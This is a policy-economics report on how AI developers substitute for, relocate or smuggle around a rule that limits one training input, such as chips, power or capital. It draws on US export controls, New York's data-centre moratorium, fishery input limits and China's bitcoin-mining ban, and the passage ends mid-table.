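# Leakage and substitution when only one AI scaling input is regulated

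## What a training run needs and which rules limit one input

Training an AI model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips until the model's internal settings fit its data. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. The developer also needs electricity, money and people with the expertise. Governments now restrict some of these inputs. The United States controls which chips may go to China and which Chinese AI companies Americans may invest in, and New York has stopped issuing permits for large new data centers. Each of these is a single-input rule, meaning that it limits one input to training and leaves the others unrestricted.

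A developer facing a rule that limits one input can use more of the unrestricted inputs or get the restricted one elsewhere. The rule mostly changes where the developer spends money if these alternatives are cheap and quick, but it slows training if they are expensive or soon run out. Much of this follows from the arithmetic of a training run.

### The compute identity

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Four factors produce it:

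C = N × p × u × T

Here N is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u the utilization (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and T the running time in seconds. Utilization stays well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. *Estimation*, the methods page for the AI model database kept by the research group Epoch AI, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs. Its example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 days of work by V100s, an older Nvidia chip. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at an assumed utilization of 0.3 the run comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. C would be the same whether 2,500 chips ran for one day or 25 chips ran for a hundred.

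In principle, then, a developer that loses half its chips can compensate by training for twice as long, but in practice the length of a run is limited. Epoch AI finds that training runs of frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and estimates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense because chips and methods improve in the meantime. On that trend, frontier runs reach the limit around 2027, give or take two years. A developer whose run takes three months could triple the training time T and so offset the loss of two thirds of its chips, while one whose run already takes eight months could add only about one month.

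Electricity limits N, although it does not appear in the formula. To estimate a run's power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power each one uses, by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building (1.08 in 2025). An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip in this field, has a rated power of 700 watts, so each one needs close to 1.4 kilowatts in all. A 50-megawatt site can therefore run about 36,000 of them.

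Electricity is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier AI model. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) broke down the development cost of four models released between 2020 and 2023. They estimated that energy made up 2–6% of the total, compared with 47–64% for computing hardware and 29–49% for research staff. On those shares, which are a few years old, doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of a model by 2–6%, and few developers would change their plans over that. A rule that denied them the power altogether would affect their plans much more.

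A developer can buy its N chips or rent them for the length of T. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to acquire, while the value it lost during the final run, plus the energy, came to $40 million. A limit on capital should therefore constrain a developer that has to buy its chips far more than one that can rent them. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

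Research skill raises u. It also lets developers train a better model with the same C, an effect the identity does not include. The standard example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that its V3 model overtook Meta's Llama 3, the next best open model, with about a tenth of the compute.

C describes a single run, but a developer also uses its chips for experiments, discarded attempts and serving customers. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up a small fraction of what developers spend on research computing. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, the median estimate is about 12%, excluding the company's Hailuo models. A developer that loses a third of its chips can therefore still protect its largest run, at least for a while, by cutting other experiments. The harm would come later, because its researchers would have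 learned less.

Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (US export rules use a related number, total processing performance or TPP, which combines operations per second with their bit length.) H100-equivalents measure only N × p, so two fleets with the same total can deliver quite different amounts of training if slower memory or slower links between chips lower u in one of them.

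### Substitution, leakage and diversion

Substitution means using more of an unregulated input to make up for less of the regulated one. A Chinese developer that may buy only weaker chips, and trains for longer on them, is substituting T for p. It still trains the model in the same country and complies with the rule. Sellers substitute too. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the American limits at the time, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s from the chip's introduction in 2024 until the restrictions of April 2025. That was about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

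Leakage is the part of a suppressed activity that reappears where the rule does not reach. If New York refuses a permit and the company builds the same data center in another state, New York has less computing but the national total is unchanged. The data center operator Digital Realty predicted in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) that the pause would likely push investment out of the state. The company opposes the pause, so its forecast is weak evidence until construction records are available. Economists express the effect as a leakage rate, the increase outside the rule's reach divided by the reduction inside it. Remote access means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data center. It is also leakage when a developer uses it to reach chips abroad that it may not import.

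Diversion is the unlawful movement of controlled chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. A Chinese developer that buys smuggled H100s obtains the restricted input itself in the restricted country, so it is neither substituting nor building elsewhere. The export is illegal, but Epoch AI notes that selling such chips inside China is not illegal there, which is why a fairly open resale market exists.

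A regulator has to distinguish diversion, leakage and substitution because they need different remedies. Better enforcement reduces diversion but does nothing about a company that builds in a neighboring state. Extending the rule to more places reduces leakage. Neither remedy helps against a developer that trains longer on permitted chips. To address that, the regulator would have to limit the other inputs as well, or limit C directly.

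### Cost premium, response time, ceiling

Three measures make the routes comparable.

The cost premium is the cost of a unit of compute obtained by a given route, divided by its cost without the rule. Suppose the permitted chip has half the speed of the banned one at the same price and power draw. The developer then needs twice the chip-hours for the same C, and the premium is 2. Both costs must be measured the same way. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates of training cost from public cloud prices were about twice as high as estimates from the cost of owning the hardware. Comparing a rented chip abroad with an owned chip at home would therefore show a premium of about 2 even with no rule in force.

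Response time is measured from the day a rule takes effect to the first recorded use of a route, and then to its use in volume. The second date matters more because a few smuggled chips are not enough to train an important model. For unlawful routes, both dates are recorded late because the record begins only when a reporter or prosecutor discovers the trade.

A route's ceiling is the most compute it can supply in a given period. Stretching a three-month run to nine months can supply at most three times the original C, however much the developer spends. A cheap, fast route with a low ceiling may matter less than a slow, expensive one that can keep growing. How steeply costs rise toward the ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another.

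### The rules that serve as test cases

No government has yet run a clean experiment on any of this. What exists is a handful of rules, most of them recent.

- October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment under license requirements aimed at China. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.) The chip limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so fast chips with slower links remained free.

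- October 17, 2023, in force from November 17. BIS replaced the link-speed test with performance density, roughly a chip's processing power for its size, and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch transshipment, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* sets out. Weaker chips such as the later H20 stayed free. So, it seemed, did renting: National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China without expressly covering chips whose computing power such an entity only rents.

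- January 2, 2025. A US Treasury rule on outbound investment took effect. It forbids Americans to invest in some Chinese companies that develop advanced AI and requires them to report other such investments. Chinese state and private money, other foreign investors and a company's own profits remain available.

- April 14, 2025. The US government told Nvidia (2025) that a license requirement for H20 exports to China would last indefinitely. It covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the very qualities that a count in H100-equivalents leaves out. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Chips below those limits, Chinese-made chips and rented capacity abroad stayed free. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

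- January and November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's more powerful H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, and a rule of November 19, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes, extended licensing to large-scale remote access.

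- July 14, 2026. New York's governor ordered a one-year halt to new environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Smaller sites, existing ones and every other state remain open. Fourteen states had seen moratorium bills by the time of Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026), and Maine's passed the legislature in April before the governor vetoed it. Grid pauses limit power more directly: the grid operator stops accepting new large connections, as Ireland's did around Dublin in the early 2020s. They leave free other regions and any power that a data center generates on its own site.

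The list omits the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 because it never went into operation. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS announced that it would not enforce the requirements due to apply from May 15 of that year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Most of these rules were not meant to cap AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the chip controls are meant to keep China from getting technology that would modernize its military. New York's governor cited utility bills and natural resources. The rules are therefore imperfect tests of what would happen under a rule that is meant to cap training, and their flaws do not all bias the evidence in the same direction.

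In some respects, the test cases probably make escape look easier than it would be under a broad and permanent limit. The chip controls apply to one group of countries. Nvidia can sell a chip barred from China to a buyer in Texas, so world compute need not fall, and companies in the restricted countries can always rent from well-stocked data centers abroad. A worldwide cap would leave no unrestricted countries to sell to or rent from. New York's halt covers one state for one year, so a company can wait for it to end. The halt also blocks many data centers that would never have trained a frontier model.

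Washington has kept changing the chip rules. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, hardly enough time for anyone to build a supply route around it, and China's own import restrictions then made the trade figures harder to interpret. A route that supplied little under these conditions might supply a great deal under a rule that stayed the same for ten years. The record is therefore a better guide to what each route costs and how fast it opens than to how large it could become.

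## Economic theory of limiting one input

Suppose a developer wants to train a model of a given size as cheaply as possible. It will divide its money so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of output, because otherwise it could gain by moving a dollar from one input to another. If a government then caps one input, another dollar's worth of that input would add more than a dollar spent on any other, but the developer isn't allowed to buy it. To reach the same output, it has to buy more of the unrestricted inputs, and each extra unit of those adds less than the one before.

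The cap makes one more unit of the restricted input worth more to the developer than its official price. Economists call the unit's value to the developer its shadow price. A smuggler or a foreign data center could charge up to the shadow price for a unit, so that price determines how profitable it is to help the developer get around the rule.

This assumes that the developer sticks to its target. It may instead settle for a smaller model, which needs less of every input. In *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) consider a firm with two inputs. When one becomes more expensive, the firm uses more of the other if the two are substitutes, and less if they are complements (inputs that make each other more useful). A limit on chips should therefore push developers toward longer runs but reduce their demand for electricity, at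 least while they keep using the same kind of chip.

### What happens when one input is halved

The usual way to put numbers on this is the constant-elasticity production function. With two inputs, A and B, and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to prices. At σ = 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of A leads the firm to raise the ratio of B to A by about 2%. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(A × B).

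Inputs A and B both start at 1, so output is also 1, and A is then halved. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, restoring output requires √0.5 + √B = 2, which gives B = 1.67. If the elasticity is 1, B has to double. If it is 0.5, the condition is 1/0.5 + 1/B = 2. The first term already equals 2, so 1/B would have to be zero, and no amount of B is enough.

With a smaller cut, all three cases have a solution. The table's last column gives the shadow price of A, assuming A and B originally cost 1 each and the firm restores its output in full.

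| Elasticity | B needed after A falls by half | B needed after A falls by a third | Shadow price of A after the one-third cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | no amount suffices | 2 | 9 |

After the one-third cut, the required quantities of B look similar, but the shadow prices differ by a factor of six. A rule that seems mild when measured by quantities can still give a developer good reason to pay a smuggler nine times the official price.

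Elasticities below 1 are not unusual. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which applies this function to AI and labor, cites an estimate of 0.5–0.7 for ordinary capital and labor in the United States. The evidence for research labor and compute is much less settled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates 2.58 with one specification and −0.10, effectively zero, with another.

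### Chips, time and power

The compute identity multiplies chips by time, so a developer with half the chips needs twice the time to reach the same compute. This matches the table's middle row, except that doubling B costs money in the table. A developer that rents by the chip-hour pays the same for half the chips over twice the time, so its cost premium is about 1 and the main burden is the delay.

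The trade ends when the delay becomes too long to be worthwhile. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives that point from a simple model in which a developer must finish by a fixed date D and chooses a starting date S. A later start gives it better hardware but less time to use it. If hardware performance per dollar, H, grows at a rate g, the compute that a dollar buys by the deadline is H(S) × (D − S), which is largest when the run lasts 1/g. Hardware progress of 0.281 a year gives a run of 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a developer largely fixes its training method at the start, and adding their growth of 0.541 a year shortens the best run to 1.2 years. The limit of about nine months comes from Epoch AI's update of this calculation, in which algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the central value is 8.6 months,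 with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2.

Developers can exceed this limit and still get most of the benefit. By the same formula, a run of twice the ideal length delivers about 74% of the effective compute that the money could have bought. A chip rule also raises the limit, because a developer that cannot get better chips next year has no reason to wait for them. Removing hardware progress from Epoch AI's figures raises the ideal length from 8.6 to about 11 months.

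The model assumes a fixed deadline, which real developers rarely have. Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has the same effect, because in any quarter the developer with the most compute-intensive model will be the one whose run was closest to the best length. This argument holds for competition with foreign rivals but is weaker among developers under the same rule, since all of them have to slow down together. The model is also a poor fit for developers who rent their chips. They do best by waiting and then training briefly on a very large number of chips, so their runs are short to begin with and they have more room to lengthen them.

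Using more chips to shorten training is harder for the largest runs, because more chips have to exchange more data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that, with current technology, this data exchange lowers utilization above 10²⁸ FLOP and makes runs beyond 10³¹ FLOP infeasible. A developer that replaces a few fast chips with many slow ones has a similar problem.

Each type of chip needs a nearly fixed amount of power, so a site with 36,000 H100s and 50 megawatts gains nothing from another 50 megawatts unless it also gets more chips. Extra power can replace good chips only by making worse ones usable. If the available chip has half the speed and the same power draw, a developer can match its old capacity with twice as many chips and twice the electricity. The extra electricity would add little to the cost of a model, since energy is only a few percent of it,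 but the developer would need permission and a grid connection to get it. A chip limit should therefore constrain developers most where power is already scarce.

Inputs need not be used in completely fixed proportions. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) capped the power of Nvidia H200s during 131 training runs of four open models, on up to 32 chips at a time. They divided the percentage fall in power by the percentage fall in training speed and got values from 1.10 to 2.67, so speed always fell by a smaller percentage than power. The cap slows a chip's arithmetic but has little effect on its memory, so jobs that depend mostly on memory slow down least. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) supports this with a test of pure matrix multiplication, in which each extra 100 watts above 500 added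 only about 10% to performance.

A developer short of power could therefore install more chips and run each of them more slowly. The gain is small. For models that use all their parameters at every step, the median value is 1.27, which means that a 30% power cut costs about 24% of speed. The same chip power could then feed 43% more chips and yield about 9% more training. Even this disappears if the rest of each server draws as much as before. On the server and cooling factors that Epoch AI uses, the site would then have room for only about 20% more chips and would end up roughly 9% slower. (The experiment comes from Emerald AI, a company with a commercial interest in flexible power use, so there is little reason to think that it understates the flexibility.)

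A cap on total training compute would stop developers from making up for fewer chips with more training time, or the reverse. But they could still improve a model's performance by using more compute for inference, when the model answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a rule covering only training is adequate provided that the regulated activity happens mostly during training and that developers can replace training compute with inference compute only up to a point.

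### Measuring leakage

The leakage rate comes from climate policy, where the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN body that reviews climate science, defines it for emissions. For compute:

leakage rate = (outside with the rule − outside without it) / (inside without the rule − inside with it)

Measuring leakage requires comparing capacity under a rule with what capacity would have been without it, which cannot be observed. In a hypothetical example, a region has 1,000 megawatts of data centers and its neighbors have 2,000. The region stops issuing permits, and two years later it still has 1,000 while the neighbors have 2,600. If the region would have grown to 1,400 without the rule and the neighbors to 2,500, the rule kept 400 megawatts from being built in the region and added 100 in the neighbors, so the leakage rate is 25%. Someone who compared only the two dates would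 see no reduction in the region and 600 new megawatts next door, and might well conclude that the rule drove the whole industry across the border.

The estimate is very sensitive to the baseline. If the neighbors would have reached 2,400 instead of 2,500, an error of only 4%, the leakage rate doubles to 50%. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* points out that production and investment also move for reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in other regions. In an industry growing as fast as AI, those reasons account for most of the movement.

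Activity can also leak without anyone relocating. The IPCC describes a price effect in which countries that cut their use of fossil fuels lower the world price, so other countries burn more. Something similar happens when Nvidia sells a chip in Texas because it is barred from selling it in China. That sale is leakage if the rule is meant to limit training worldwide, but if the rule is meant to limit China, the only relevant increase is in the compute that Chinese developers use outside China.

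Estimates of leakage in climate research vary widely. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 25 modeling studies and found leakage rates from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. A rate can be negative because cleaner technology developed under the rule spreads to places without one. In AI, this kind of spillover would work against a regulator trying to limit capabilities, because efficient training methods invented under a chip limit help every developer who learns of them.

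Wider coverage reduced leakage in these models. Bringing a further 10% of world emissions under the scheme lowered the estimated leakage rate by 4.7 percentage points. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's effort. Studies done after the fact find that investment relocated and that electricity trade between American states shifted, but their results on trade in goods are mixed. The modeled percentages are therefore a poor basis for estimating leakage for chips. The effect of coverage should carry over better, because it depends on how many unregulated alternatives remain.

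### Why responses grow over time

When a rule first takes effect, a developer can do little more than lengthen a training run or cancel some experiments. After some months it can rent computing capacity elsewhere, and after some years it can build its own there. These added options cannot raise the cost of reaching a given target, because the developer can ignore them.

Paul Samuelson brought the Le Chatelier principle into economics in 1947 from the study of chemical equilibrium. In its original form, as Milgrom and Roberts (1996) state it in *The LeChatelier Principle*, demand for a good responds more strongly to its own price in the long run than in the short run. A quantity limit works like a price rise because it raises the shadow price of the restricted input. Since the quantity stays fixed, the shadow price should then fall as alternatives become available. If the supply of smuggled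 chips does not change, buyers should pay the highest premium for them early on.

*Bystander on the Fence* (2026), a model of the sanctions on Russian oil, leaves 2022 out of its data partly because buyers could not yet switch between oil suppliers in the first year.

Dekel and colleagues prove a very general form of the principle. The firm picks its inputs to maximize profit minus the cost of changing from its old choice. The main condition on that cost is that a smaller change in any input never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. The inputs must also all be complements, unless there are only two. The firm's short-run choice then lies between its old choice and its new long-run choice.

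AI training breaks these conditions in several places.

- Its inputs are mixed. Chips and time are substitutes, while chips and power are mostly complements, and the theorem does not cover three or more inputs related in different ways. Samuelson himself noted that the principle can fail for large changes when inputs switch from one relation to the other. *The Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996) shows that it still holds on average under weak conditions, so it remains a reasonable default.

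- Some adjustments are lumpy. In one of Dekel and colleagues' examples the best long-run change is 2 units but any change smaller than 3 is impossible, so the firm goes straight to 3 and overshoots. A company that can only build abroad in units of a whole data center might do the same.

- Some quick responses run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that even if new capacity arrives more slowly, leading developers could raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the chips they have. After that there is little left to reassign.

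- Rules change. The result that the firm adjusts steadily further over time applies to a single, permanent shift, which the short-lived restriction on the H20 was not.

### The ladder of routes

A developer that knows its options will use the cheapest way around a limit until that route can supply no more, then move to the next cheapest. Suppose it needs 100 units of compute, and that smuggled chips can supply 20 units at 1.2 times the normal cost, rented chips abroad another 50 at 1.6 times, and weaker permitted chips the rest at 2.5 times. Both the figures and the order of the routes are invented. The total cost is 20 × 1.2 + 50 × 1.6 + 30 × 2.5 = 179, an average of 1.79 times the normal cost.

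If enforcement ends the smuggling, the developer rents the same 50 units and gets the other 50 from weaker chips, which raises its average premium to 2.05. If the government closes the rental route instead, the premium rises to 2.24. Closing a route increases the developer's total bill by the route's capacity times the difference between its unit cost and that of the most expensive route in use, which is 20 × 1.3 = 26 for smuggling and 50 × 0.9 = 45 for renting. Closing the cheapest and most scandalous route is therefore not necessarily the most worthwhile choice.

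The average of 1.79 also holds only if sellers charge no more than the route costs them. A smuggler who knows that the buyer's alternative costs 2.5 can charge nearly that much. The developer may then pay close to 2.5 for everything, and smugglers and foreign landlords would keep the difference. A high black-market price is therefore evidence that the buyer's alternatives are expensive, but it doesn't necessarily mean that smuggling is difficult.

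Chinese buyers appear to have moved to more expensive routes as cheaper ones closed. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the American rule of October 2023 seems to have covered the relevant chips well enough that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. The order in which developers turn to these routes also depends on time, because a developer in a hurry will take an expensive route that is open now over a cheap one that opens next year.

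### Whether a leaky rule is worthless

A common argument against chip controls is that they achieve nothing because developers get around them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a version of this argument, arguing that export controls on semiconductors have done little to preserve a lasting advantage. It points to Chinese success in training on Nvidia's H800 as proof that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls hindered innovation at the affected firms.

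Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The H800 was one of the fast chips with slower links that the 2022 rule did not restrict, so much of this success was due to where the rule set its limits. The study of thirty companies measured innovation at semiconductor firms, not what Chinese AI developers pay for compute.

In some markets, firms can get around a restriction by switching to a substitute. When the United States put a tariff on Spanish olive oil, some exporters supplied American buyers with oil from countries outside the tariff and kept their revenue, as *How exporters neutralized an increase in tariffs* (2023) documents. The substitute was cheap, plentiful and quick to obtain. Exporters whose brand depended on Spanish origin faced the same tariff but could not switch.

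Crude oil is a more instructive case because the sanctions had an effect despite almost complete leakage. In the year after the European embargo and the price cap, Russia's seaborne crude exports to the sanctioning countries fell by about 91% while its total exports hardly changed, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). Measured by volume, the leakage rate was close to 100%. But Russia had to sell at a discount to find new buyers. *Bystander on the Fence* isolates the part of that discount due to sanctions by comparing the price gap to North Sea oil in 2023–2025 with the gap in 2021. Crude is among the easiest goods to redirect. *Economic Power in International Trade* ranks machinery and specialized inputs among the hardest. AI chips probably lie somewhere between, because each one is a standard product that is easy to resell, but a training run needs thousands that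 work together.

In the invented ladder, a developer with a fixed budget of 100 could buy 100 units of compute without the rule. With all three leakage routes open, it can buy 67.5 units, so the rule still removes about a third of its compute. With smuggling closed, it can buy 58.

Algorithmic progress would eventually make up for that loss. If efficiency triples each year, the developer with 67.5 units reaches a given capability about four months late, and the one with 58 about six months late. The critics' best point is that a leaky rule only delays the developer, and the delay may be short. Their usual conclusion still does not follow, because unrestricted rivals can use better algorithms too. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees argues for this reason that developers with more compute will stay ahead. The restricted developer remains behind, which matters if the goal is to preserve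 one country's lead over another, but the rule delays the date on which anyone in the restricted country reaches a dangerous capability by only a few months.

Even that benefit may shrink, because high shadow prices make it worthwhile to build data centers abroad or develop domestic chips. The ceilings on these routes can be low in the first year and much higher by the fifth. A leaky rule is therefore likely to be worth most early on, before those investments mature.

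The effect of a control also depends on how much compute the target needs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the American chip controls, despite their flaws, have worked reasonably well at weakening China's ability to maintain a frontier AI ecosystem, but are unlikely to stop an adversary that wants to use frontier AI as a weapon. The ladder supports the same conclusion, since an economy that needs all 100 units has to pay for the expensive routes, while a military program that needs 20 can get them all from the cheapest route at a premium of 1.2.

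## Natural experiments in fishing and bitcoin mining

Fisheries regulators have limited single inputs since the 1960s, and economists have measured how boat owners responded. Nobody owns the fish in the sea, so an owner who holds back leaves more for competitors. Owners therefore keep buying larger boats, bigger engines and better gear until the extra cost has used up the profits (Kompas, Grafton and colleagues, 2009, *Development of methods and information to support the assessment of economic performance*). Regulators often tried to stop this by restricting the number of boats, their size or their days at sea.

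### Smaller boats with more gear

Canada restricted the number of salmon boats in British Columbia in 1969 and capped the tonnage of each boat in 1971. Economists disagreed about whether such limits could work. Some believed that boats use their inputs in nearly fixed proportions, which would make a tonnage cap hard to escape, while others thought that owners had many substitutes for tonnage. *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (Dupont, 1991) tested these views against data.

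The ordinary elasticity of substitution assumes that a firm chooses all its inputs freely, which is false under a cap. Dupont instead used the elasticity of intensity, which is the percentage change in an unrestricted input when the restricted one rises by 1%. A negative value means that owners replace the restricted input with the unrestricted one. The two measures can differ greatly. An earlier study of the unregulated New England trawl fishery found that a 1% rise in the price of capital increased labor use by 0.726% and reduced capital use by 2.821%, so each 1% of capital lost brought only about 0.26% more labor. Using the 0.726% figure to predict the effect of a cap that cut capital by 1% would overestimate the labor response almost threefold.

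Dupont's *Input Controls in a Fishery* (1990), the conference version of the study, gives the detailed estimates for salmon. It uses 1982 data on 245 boats from a random survey to estimate, for each of four boat types, how the catch and the use of labor, fuel and gear varied with prices, tonnage, fishing days and fish stocks. For seine boats, which surround fish with a large net, the elasticities with respect to tonnage were −0.43 for gear, −0.01 for labor and 0.34 for fuel. A 10% cut in tonnage thus led to about 4% more gear, 3% less fuel and almost no change in crew. On boats that combined gillnets with trolling lines, all three elasticities were positive, so a smaller boat also used less gear, labor and fuel. Troll boats behaved much like seine boats, and plain gillnet boats like the combination boats.

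The tonnage cap therefore seems to have worked on two of the four types, which together landed 38% of the fish. Seine boats landed another 38%, though they made up only 8% of the fleet. The evidence is fairly thin. The figure for seine gear is based on 21 boats and has a standard error of 0.25, and the survey compares different boats in one year instead of following the same boats before and after the cap. It also measures how much gear owners added, not how much of the lost catch they recovered.

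Australia's northern prawn fishery allows a better estimate of the cost. From the mid-1980s, boat owners needed one permit unit for every cubic meter of hull and another for every kilowatt of engine power. They responded by towing larger nets. During most of the 1990s, the average headrope, the rope along the top of the net's mouth, grew longer while the number of hull and engine units fell.

Kompas, Che and Grafton (2004), in *Technical efficiency effects of input controls*, used vessel data from 1990 to 2000 to estimate a stochastic production frontier, the largest catch a boat could land with its inputs after allowing for luck. A boat's efficiency is its actual catch as a share of that maximum. Efficiency was higher on boats with larger hulls and engines and lower on boats with longer headropes. Owners had replaced the restricted inputs, hull and engine size, with headrope length, which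 was a worse input. In the 2009 report, which covers 138 boats, average efficiency fell from 75.1% in 1994 to 68.2% in 2000.

At the later figure, boats landed about 9% less with the same inputs, a cost premium of roughly 1.1. The full premium may have been higher, because the limits were already about ten years old in 1994 and some of the loss had probably occurred by then. But catches of these prawns depend heavily on the weather, and the fall in average efficiency only coincided with the tighter limits, so the differences between boats are stronger evidence than the trend.

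In 1987 the regulator of the same fishery made boats tow two nets instead of four, and Kompas and colleagues report that fishing power was back at its old level after four years. Between 1970 and 1998, a boat's catching ability per day grew by about 6.7% a year. Total days fished fell to 55% of their 1998 level by 2002, partly because of new restrictions and partly because prawn prices dropped. If catching ability kept growing at 6.7% a year, it would cancel that reduction in about nine years. The growth rate includes substitution by boat owners in response to the rules, but it also includes satellite navigation and better knowledge of the fishing grounds, which would have raised catches without any rule.

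In 2000, regulators replaced the hull and engine limits with a limit on headrope length, which they cut by a quarter in 2002 and again in 2005. Kompas and colleagues expected owners to go back to larger boats and engines. The fleet shrank from more than 250 boats to 52 by 2007–08, but this took decades of repeated cuts and several buyback programs.

### Halibut and the move to catch quotas

Alaska's halibut managers limited the total catch by closing the season once the limit was reached. Since anyone could join the fishery, more boats came and reached the limit sooner. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) reports that the season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980, and to a race of two or three days by the late 1980s. Around 3,500 boats took part in the mid-1980s. Almost any vessel would do, including open skiffs and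 converted crab boats. The race lowered the quality of the fish, caused deaths and injuries, and regularly led to catches above the limit.

In 1983 the regional fishery council proposed a three-year freeze on new entrants. The White House budget office objected that a freeze would not end the race among the boats already in the fishery, and the Secretary of Commerce rejected it. As individual quotas became likely, fishermen expected to receive them free, based on their past catches. Some therefore joined the fishery or postponed retirement, and others kept fishing at a loss to build a catch record. A regulator that planned to divide an AI compute allowance according to past use would give developers a similar reason to build early.

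In 1992, Canada gave each of its halibut boats a share of the catch. Prices rose because boats could deliver fish outside the short Alaskan season, and this did much to win over fishermen in Alaska, where individual quotas began in 1995. Owners no longer gained by reaching the fish first. NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) lists the new season as March 15 to November 15, eight months instead of a few days. Most halibut had been sold frozen, but now most was sold fresh. Kotlarov notes that value moved from processors to fishermen and that researchers have linked the program to the decline of remote fishing communities.

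Quotas can fail too. Australia introduced them in its south east trawl fishery in 1992 but set many of them so high that boats rarely reached them, and catches of some species were as low as 30% of the limit. Boats spent more hours trawling. Kompas and colleagues also note that a limit on the total catch produces the same race as an input limit unless each owner has a guaranteed share. In Alaska, an electronic system deducted every landing from the owner's account, so the quota could limit catches and managers could check compliance.

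### How far the comparison with training goes

The closest AI equivalent of a catch quota is a cap on training compute, though the resemblance is incomplete because fish are the final product and compute is not. The cap would become less restrictive as methods improved, much as the hull limit did, but far more quickly. If methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, they would offset a 45% cut in six or seven months, whereas prawn boats would need nine years.

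The salmon results also suggest that one rule could affect AI developers very differently depending on how they work. A developer with spare time in its schedule or strong engineers resembles a seine boat, while one already at the limit of both has little room to substitute. The pressure to respond may be weaker in AI, however, because a boat takes fish that others could have caught, but one company's training run doesn't use up another's chips unless both depend on the same limited supply. A national cap without individual shares would create such a shared limit.

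### China's bitcoin mining ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a rule that forces computing hardware to move. Miners run specialized machines that guess solutions to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays new bitcoins to whoever finds one. The number of guesses per second is the hashrate, measured for the whole network in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. When China cracked down on mining in May and June 2021, owners could no longer lawfully run their machines there, but they could still ship them abroad.

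The standard data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. The table combines figures from its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) with monthly shares from its mining map, as reproduced by The Cryptonomist, a trade site. The American share for September comes from the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.

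| Month | China's recorded share | US recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 53% | 11% |
| March 2021 | 49% | 16% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% |
| May 2021 | 44% | 17% |
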